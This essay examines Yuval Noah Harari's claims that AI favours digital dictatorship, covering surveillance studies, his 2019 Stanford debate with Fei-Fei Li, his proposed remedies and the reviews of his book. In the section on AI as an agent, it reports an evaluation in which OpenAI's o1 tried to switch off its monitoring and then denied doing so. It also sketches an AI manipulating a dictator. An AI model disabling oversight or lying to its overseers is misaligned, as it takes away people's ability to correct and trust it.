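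The story is broadly true. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that an Israeli police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest and said officers had released the man once they realized the mistake. Some of Harari's details are less reliable. He writes that the post was taken down because "you can never be too careful", which suggests that the authorities removed it, but Magid reports that the man deleted it himself. Harari also blames a confusion between two similar Arabic words. Commenters on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) could not agree on how the error arose, and some doubted that explanation because the word he gives means "slaughter" rather than "hurt".

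Harari leaves out the most telling detail, that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. One could have corrected the bad translation in seconds, but the police had little reason to ask, because a wrongful arrest had almost no consequences for them.

Israel's collection of data has since grown. In March 2025 the *Guardian*, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that the military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was training a language model on intercepted conversations. In August they reported that the unit had stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers, and in September Microsoft cut off some of its services to the unit. This supports Harari's claim that a state can monitor a whole population. It supports his claim about dictatorships less well, because Israel holds competitive elections for its own citizens and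 monitors people who cannot vote in them.

### What facial recognition did for the police in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI helps an autocrat stay in power. It combines news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of local governments' purchases from facial-recognition firms. After unrest, the police bought more of the technology, mostly in the following quarter.

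It was harder to find out whether the AI worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might show more unrest in places with more AI, even if the AI was suppressing it. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which police can't control. Some weather conditions make people more likely to gather when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country. The researchers asked whether these conditions led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

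An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, though this estimate is imprecise and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Where the police had also bought surveillance cameras, the reduction was at least half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the calmer places were simply better run.

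The companies also benefited. Two years after a first police contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about 49 percent more software, including commercial products, and was three times as likely to have begun exporting. This fits Harari's suspicion that repression and technical progress can support each other. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

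These results conflict with Yang's less than they seem to. A censor's algorithm has to interpret what people say, and people can change how they say it. A facial recognition camera only has to match a face, which identifies a person whether they are frightened or contented, although a mask can hide it. Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly argue that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, but much worse at finding suspects among millions of ordinary people. Harari's prediction therefore holds up better for policing the streets than for reading minds or running an economy.

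The technology has limits even in the streets. Iran installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the Islamic dress code, but many women went on breaking it, and the cameras did not prevent the mass uprising of January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by shooting people, and that it may have killed more than 30,000. Law finds it unclear whether AI has made control cheaper overall in China. He cites a Taiwanese estimate that the country spent 1.33 trillion yuan on domestic "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion.

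### People and countries that nobody needs

Harari also thinks AI could lead to dictatorship through its effect on work. People who lose their economic value may lose their political power too, and he thinks irrelevance is much harder to fight than exploitation. He doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that exploited workers can put pressure on their employers by striking, an option people without jobs don't have. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review similarly argues that replacing human labour with AI will concentrate wealth and leave civil society less able to resist.

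Oil states are a rough precedent, since their governments can fund themselves from a resource that few citizens help to produce. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So the emergence of a useless class seems more dangerous where people have yet to win political rights than where courts and elections already protect them.

Police and soldiers are a special case because every dictator has needed many of them, and they have sometimes refused to fire. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of those they did hire worked at desks. This is a small step in the direction Harari feared, though still far from a regime that needs nobody.

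At Davos in 2020 he extended the argument from classes to countries and made his comparison with 19th-century imperialism. He asked what would happen to Mexico once it was cheaper to make textiles in California. He also asked whether a country would remain independent or become a data colony if someone in San Francisco or Beijing knew the medical history, affairs and corrupt dealings of every politician, judge and journalist in it.

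Those are two separate dangers, and neither depends much on mass data, despite the name. Mexico's textile workers would lose their jobs to cheap automation regardless of who held their medical records. Blackmail requires secrets about a few thousand influential people, and spies were collecting such secrets long before computers. The unequal outcome still looks plausible. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, also expect the United States and China to control the future of AI and warn that most other countries could be left behind.

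Between those two countries, chips have mattered more than Harari's emphasis on data implied. Modern language models learn largely from text on the internet, much of which laboratories in either country can collect, so China's files on its citizens give it no obvious lead. American export controls do hold Chinese companies back, because since October 2022 they have restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips, and companies need many of these to train the largest models. Computing power is one of the three factors in Harari's hacking equation, but he hardly mentions who can get it when he argues that AI would favour dictatorship.

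Although the Chinese state has the power to gather all data in one place, its regulations also stop companies from using data it considers too dangerous. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, developers of generative AI must in practice keep politically sensitive material out of their training data and filter their models' output.

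### From obedient tool to agent

Harari's argument assumed that AI would do what its owners wanted. In the *Atlantic* essay, he dismissed the robot rebellions of science fiction because he saw no reason to think that AI would become conscious as it became more intelligent. He wrote that people should fear AI because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel".

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can do something its owners didn't want without being conscious. It may have a badly chosen goal, or it may reach a good goal in a way nobody thought to forbid.

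Harari abandoned the premise in *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks. There he calls AI an agent rather than a tool, because it can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself. He repeated this at Davos in January 2026, comparing AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

*Nexus* still warns that AI could give a tyrant total surveillance, but adds that he would also have reasons to fear the technology. One is that a regime cannot frighten a chatbot. Russia's constitution promises freedom of speech, and Russians know not to take this promise literally, but it is hard to teach a chatbot such doublespeak. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, describes the hopeful view that chatbots may undermine dictatorships because they are difficult to censor. China tries to prevent this with rules on training data and filters.

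The other reason is more serious, and it undermines Harari's own argument from 2018. The more information and power a ruler gathers in one place, the more he depends on whatever sorts that information for him. To take power in a democracy, an AI would have to get past courts, parliaments, newspapers and millions of voters, while in a dictatorship it might need to manipulate only one suspicious man. Harari's precedent is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what news reached him.

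No AI has done anything of the kind to a head of state, but in tests AI models have already broken the obedience that Harari once took for granted. In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research reported on o1, a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Researchers gave it a goal and let it find out that it was being monitored. In a small share of runs it tried to switch off the monitoring, and when they questioned it afterwards it usually denied it.

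## The debate with Fei-Fei Li, the remedies and the public reaction

In April 2019 Harari put his argument to Fei-Fei Li, who builds AI, at Stanford. Li co-directed the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which had opened a month earlier. The audience filled all 1,705 seats of Memorial Auditorium, according to The Stanford Daily's *Fei-Fei Li and Yuval Noah Harari discuss humanizing artificial intelligence* (2019). Li told Harari that she envied philosophers, because they can pose questions without having to answer them.

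Li agreed that hacking humans was worth worrying about, but not that the danger began when AI researchers talked to biologists. She said they had been talking from the start, since neuroscience inspired the first work on AI, and machine learning was now using data from patients' bodies to improve their care. Harari replied that the benefits were part of the danger, because nobody would go down this path without them. He expected health to win easily in a contest with privacy. His reply explains why people in a free country would hand over the biometric data that his hacking equation requires.

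### Love, flu and the rule of law

Harari asked Li whether anything in humans is unhackable by definition, and she suggested love. He told her to ask Tinder. She said she hoped love was more than dating, and he conceded that Buddhist loving kindness might be a harder case. But he considered mammalian courtship a biological process like any other. If AI can monitor and predict flu, he asked in Thompson's transcript, "what's the essential difference between flu and love?" He argued that a machine would not have to feel love to predict or manipulate it.

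The comparison with flu shows that love is not off limits in principle, but Harari has to show more than that. Flu is much the same illness in everyone, and a laboratory can test for the virus, whereas love depends on how two particular people affect each other. In 2017 the psychologists Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel gave a machine-learning program more than 100 facts that speed-daters had reported about themselves. It could partly predict who would be keen on others in general and who would be popular, but not who would especially like whom. Better data, such as heart rate, might improve on questionnaires, but a matchmaker would need the prediction that the program could not make.

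Thompson asked whether a vastly more powerful phone could make him fall in love with somebody in the audience. Harari talked about whether machines could be conscious, then repeated that they don't need to be conscious to manipulate people, but he never said whether the phone could do it.

Li objected that the conversation rested on two assumptions. The first was that AI could reach as far as consciousness and love. She said "we're very, very, very far from that" and that hype was already a problem. The second was that a few people with powerful AI would act in a world with nobody else in it. She said societies had faced dangerous technologies before and had largely contained them with laws, moral codes and international agreements.

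Harari answered that AI did not have to be nearly so powerful, because it only had to know people better than they know themselves. This addresses her first assumption but not her second. If people are easy to hack, laws against it are more urgent but no less likely to work.

Harari came closer to an answer when Thompson imagined two countries, one that makes its engineers study ethics and explain their algorithms, and another that tells them to go and build. Harari thought it very likely that cooperation would break down and an arms race would follow. His answer implied that laws can restrain a bad actor inside a country but do much less about a rival government. He also thought this race would be worse than the nuclear one, because governments would use AI every day, while the weapons in the nuclear race went unused. By his account, nuclear weapons even protected Western freedom, because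 countries that relied on them did not have to mobilize their whole societies to match the Soviet army.

Li also doubted Harari's comparison with 19th-century imperialism, the basis of his warning about data colonies. She argued that a paper written at Stanford that week would be free to read anywhere in the world. Harari replied that someone in Yemen, Nicaragua or Gaza could download the paper but would not have the data or infrastructure to use it, and that even Europe had no Google or Tencent of its own.

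AI has since become more open than Li described. Companies, many of them Chinese, now publish trained models as well as papers, and a student in Nicaragua can run a small model on a laptop without any data of her own. Training a leading model still takes enormous numbers of scarce chips, so Harari's reply holds for countries that want to build AI but is much weaker for people who want to use it.

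### The refused loan

Li wanted AI that can explain its decisions, partly because people would be harder to cheat if an algorithm had to show its reasoning. Thompson pointed out that people can't reliably explain their decisions either. He could tell a story about why he had hired one person and not another, but he didn't know whether it was true. Li replied that computers do many things that people find hard, such as multiplication.

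Harari doubted that an explanation would help, even if the AI could give one. In his example, a bank refuses a customer a loan on the basis of 2,517 data points. One is that he applied on a Monday, and people who apply on Mondays are 0.075 percent less likely to repay. The complete explanation fills a book. Harari thought this was in some ways better than a human banker, who would make something up, but the customer would still not understand why he was refused.

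Li compared it to the numbers she had just received from her annual physical, which her doctor could interpret. She said engineers have failed if they throw 2,000 probabilities at a customer. Harari feared that some things cannot be made simple enough, and asked how many presidents and prime ministers understand the financial system.

His example is weaker than it looks, because the customer does not need all 2,517 weights. He wants to know what would have got him the loan, and a factor as small as the Monday one matters only if he was right on the borderline. If three or four factors explain most of a refusal, the bank can name them, and since the 1970s American law has required lenders to give the main reasons. A refusal that does come from hundreds of tiny factors is harder to explain, and any short explanation of it would be a story much like the banker's.

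An audience member asked whether explainable algorithms would be less accurate. Li saw no mathematical reason why they should be. If they were, she said, society could decide to accept the loss, as it accepts the small inconvenience of seat belts.

### The pace of progress since then

The 2018 *Atlantic* essay says that human intelligence will probably far exceed computer intelligence in numerous fields "at least for a few more decades". On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Understanding AI reported the release in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude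 "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Harari, the more alarmist of the two, had underestimated AI. His "a few more decades" was much too long for mathematics, which is about as intellectual as a field can be. One proof does not show that people have lost their lead in numerous fields, and they still do many kinds of work better than AI.

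Li's "very, very, very far" is a different sort of claim because it was about consciousness and love. Stanford HAI's *The Historian and The Technologist* (2019), her own institute's account of the evening, also presents the remark that way. A proof about prime numbers does not show whether a machine can feel anything. Harari made the same distinction in a New York Times interview, *Watch Out Workers, Algorithms Are Coming to Replace You — Maybe* (2018), where he defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems and consciousness as the ability to feel things such as pain, love and hate.

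The speed does count against Li's confidence in institutions. Seat belts, her own example of a sensible rule, became compulsory equipment in new American cars only in 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T.

### What Harari proposed

Harari's first remedy was to regulate the ownership of data. He told the Stanford audience that nobody was going to stop research in biology or computer science, so data was the easiest of the three factors in his equation to control. He did not say what the rules should be. In his *Atlantic* essay, he asked whether the data about his DNA, his brain and his life belonged to him, the government, a corporation or humanity, but he did not answer the question.

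Data ownership may be the wrong remedy. People who own their data can sell it, and Harari complains that they already give it up for free email and cat videos. Ownership would also do little to protect the teenager in his example, because an algorithm that detects sexual orientation from eye movements would be trained on other people's data and would then need only a few minutes of the boy's.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen remedies other than data ownership. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation had already been in force for months when the essay appeared. It lets people see, correct, move and delete data about themselves without making them owners, and it has stricter rules for health data and for biometric data that identify a person. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.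 The ban addresses Harari's fears more directly than any rule on ownership would, though it does not cover the police. China's privacy law of 2021 restrains companies far more than the state, so it offers little protection against a digital dictatorship.

He also asked engineers to build tools that inherently work better in a decentralized system than in a centralized one, and called such tools the best defence of democracy. When Thompson asked how to build one, Harari said, "I'm not an engineer, I don't know." He had heard that blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, was promising, but he wasn't sure.

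The request is harder to meet than it sounds. With a method called federated learning, engineers can already train a model on millions of phones without collecting the raw data, but the company running the process still ends up with the model. And a government that held all the data could run any decentralized procedure on its own computers, so decentralization can't produce better results through calculation alone. Its advantage would have to come from people, who may tell a doctor or a local newspaper things they would hide from the state.

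Harari's most original proposal was an AI "sidekick". Its owner would pay for it, perhaps a lot, and it would follow her everywhere and learn all about her, but only to protect her from manipulation by other AIs. He compared it to antivirus software for the brain. Thompson objected that a more powerful AI could manipulate the sidekick. Harari thought the sidekick would have an advantage because it knew its owner so well. Li asked who would be accountable for what it did, and he had no answer.

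An AI sidekick would have a harder job than antivirus software, which can look for code known to be harmful. The sidekick would have to distinguish manipulation from a good argument that changes its owner's mind. It would also hold the information about its owner that a hacker wants. And an owner who let it decide which messages to trust would still be transferring authority to an algorithm, even if it was a friendlier one.

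By 2026 many people have AI agents that read their email, shop for them and write their software, so the technology for Harari's idea largely exists, but the agents lack the loyalty to their users that he wanted. Most depend on models that run on a large company's servers, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Models that people run on their own machines are closer to what Harari wanted, but they are usually weaker, and few people use them to protect themselves from manipulation.

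Harari advised individuals to know themselves. He said Socrates and the Buddha had given the same advice, but in their day the king was not competing to know you better. Self-knowledge would at least give people more time, since governments and corporations would "have more ground to cover". Harari himself practises Vipassana, a form of silent meditation, for two hours a day and on a retreat of a month or more each year. The *Atlantic* essay proposes that for every dollar and minute spent on improving AI, people should spend a dollar and a minute on developing human consciousness.

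Lev-Ram (2019), in *When Artificial Intelligence Knows Too Much (or Too Little) About You*, noted that knowing yourself is easier said than done, as Harari's late discovery that he was gay shows. Few people could meditate for two hours a day, and nobody has shown that those who do are harder to manipulate.

The proposal closest to being carried out was ethics training for engineers. Harari wanted it in every computer science degree, and he wanted companies to include people with a background in ethics or politics on their design teams from the start. Li replied that more than 300 students had signed up that term for a Stanford course on computers, ethics and public policy. This remedy is limited because engineers don't usually decide what a company sells. When Harari visited X, a research division of Google's parent company Alphabet, in 2018, the younger employees worried that their work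 was making society less free, while the executives generally thought that it did good.

Harari was vaguest about global rules. He said that only cooperation between countries could prevent an arms race, and that his job was to make people see that humanity loses no matter who wins it. He did not say what a treaty should forbid or how anyone would check compliance. The Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but the treaty lets governments exempt their national security work, which is where an arms race would take place.

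A February 2020 *New Yorker* profile of Harari, reposted by Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University, described his talks as ending in a "policy shrug". Harari told the magazine that he did not know the answer and did not expect to find it, even if he took three years off to think.

### The reviews

Reviewers of *21 Lessons* largely agreed that it offered few answers, but disagreed about whether that mattered. Bill Gates, whose *New York Times* review is also online as Madan's *The greatest problems of the XXI century*, called the book fascinating and summed up its big idea in one word, "Meditate". He was taking a meditation course and found the case for it compelling. He did not blame Harari for failing to say what would give life meaning once most people no longer had to work, since nobody else had managed it.

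Gates was less convinced about data. He doubted that it would replace land and machinery as the asset that divides rich from poor, because information is becoming more widely available and the advantage comes from knowing how to use it. He also complained that Harari lumps together data on the shoes a person buys and the diseases in her genes, though different people collect these data, for different purposes and under different safeguards. This distinction is useful because a rule strict enough for genomes would be far too strict for shoe purchases, so "regulate the ownership of data" can't be a single policy.

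Jenni Russell, in *The Times*, admired the urgency of *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* and thought its lessons were "less about answers than pleading with us" to respond to the threats. The *Irish Times* review defended Harari's advice to be bewildered rather than panic as a reasonable attitude to forces nobody fully understands. Helen Lewis, in the *Guardian*, was less enthusiastic but admired the ambition and breadth of his work. John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* saw flashes of intellectual adventure but thought the book was probably the least illuminating of Harari's three, with many observations recycled from the other two.

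Gavin Jacobson, in the New Statesman, found the lessons "either too vague or too hollow to provide any meaningful guidance", citing among his examples the advice to focus on reality when you wake up. His larger complaint was that Harari, who argues in *Sapiens* that humans came to dominate the planet because they cooperate, responds to political crises in this book by telling individuals to observe their own minds. Jacobson went too far in saying that the book offers no thoughts on collective action, since it calls for regulating data and globalizing politics, but it gives those ideas only a few lines and devotes its final chapter to meditation.

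The historian Dominic Sandbrook, in *Get with the Programme*, his review for the *Literary Review*, judged the book "almost completely worthless". He supported this mostly by citing Harari's own sentences, such as "Humans have bodies" and the observation that all flags but one are rectangular. On work, he pointed out that the *Daily Mirror* had run a series called "Robot Revolution" in 1955. He is right that the book is padded. But an old worry can still come true, and he did not discuss Harari's argument that this time is different because machines now compete for mental as well as manual work.

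Specialists took less notice. Narayanan's attack on Harari's science in Current Affairs quotes Steven Gunn, Harari's Oxford supervisor, who thought that *Sapiens* had "leapfrogged" expert criticism by asking such large questions.

### Popular with the people he warned about

During Harari's tour of California in autumn 2018, Netflix chief executive Reed Hastings co-hosted a dinner for him, and the heads of X invited him to visit. Nellie Bowles, who travelled with him for The New York Times (2018), found him puzzled by the welcome. He said his message might not threaten technology executives, and that if so, he might be missing something. He knew from history that elites do not pamper people who frighten them, and he worried about becoming their "intellectual entertainment".

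Some of Harari's appeal was personal. Hastings admired him for carrying no phone and spending weeks off the grid, and said, "We see in him who we wish we were." Jack Dorsey, who then ran Twitter, singled out the chapter on meditation. Harari suspected that others came to him because they were frightened by what they were doing.

The *New Yorker* profile offers a less flattering explanation, that executives would rather worry about the distant future than rewrite their privacy policies. Harari made this easy for them by describing the harm done by a company like Facebook as bugs that good engineers were trying to fix. He preferred to work with such companies for as long as possible rather than treat them as the enemy. His warning was also a compliment to companies that sell advertising, which have little reason to resent a famous historian for telling the world that their algorithms can read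 and steer people's feelings.

The Israeli historian Danny Gutwein offered a political explanation. In Madan's *Yuval Noah Harari Became the Pet Ideologist of the Liberal Elites*, he argued that Harari turns public problems into private ones, and so protects the people who profit from the present economic order. His best evidence is the chapter on Facebook, which he says asks the company to reform voluntarily and so draws attention away from demands for government regulation. But Harari does call for regulating data, the raw material of Facebook's business, and Gutwein's suggestion that Mark Zuckerberg took his contrite manner before the US Senate from Harari is guesswork. The simpler explanation, that Harari's demands were too vague to cost anyone money, is enough.

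Harari's popularity lasted. When Jeff Bezos testified to Congress by video in 2020, two of the six books viewers could make out on the shelf behind him were Harari's, according to The Atlantic (2024).

### The Russian edition

In July 2019 Russian journalists noticed that the new Russian translation of *21 Lessons* differed from the original. The chapter on post-truth originally opened with Vladimir Putin's false statements about the Russian seizure of Crimea in 2014, but the translation replaced them with false statements by Donald Trump. Harari's representatives confirmed that he had authorized the change.

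Leonid Bershidsky, in the *Moscow Times*, called the changes to the Russian edition cowardice. In *Haaretz*, Nettanel Slyomovics accused Harari of sacrificing the liberal ideas he claimed to represent. Harari replied that he had been warned that the censors would block the book because of a few examples. He said he could either replace them or publish nothing in Russia, and he thought it important to reach readers in a leading world power. He said the book remained very critical of Putin's regime, "just without naming names".

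This defence is serious, since a general argument about propaganda may do Russian readers more good than no book at all. But the edit was made in the chapter on how governments lie, and it removed the lie that Russian readers were most likely to have been told. Harari had also written in the introduction that after some soul-searching he "chose free discussion over self-censorship", a line that Sandbrook had mocked a year earlier for its self-importance.
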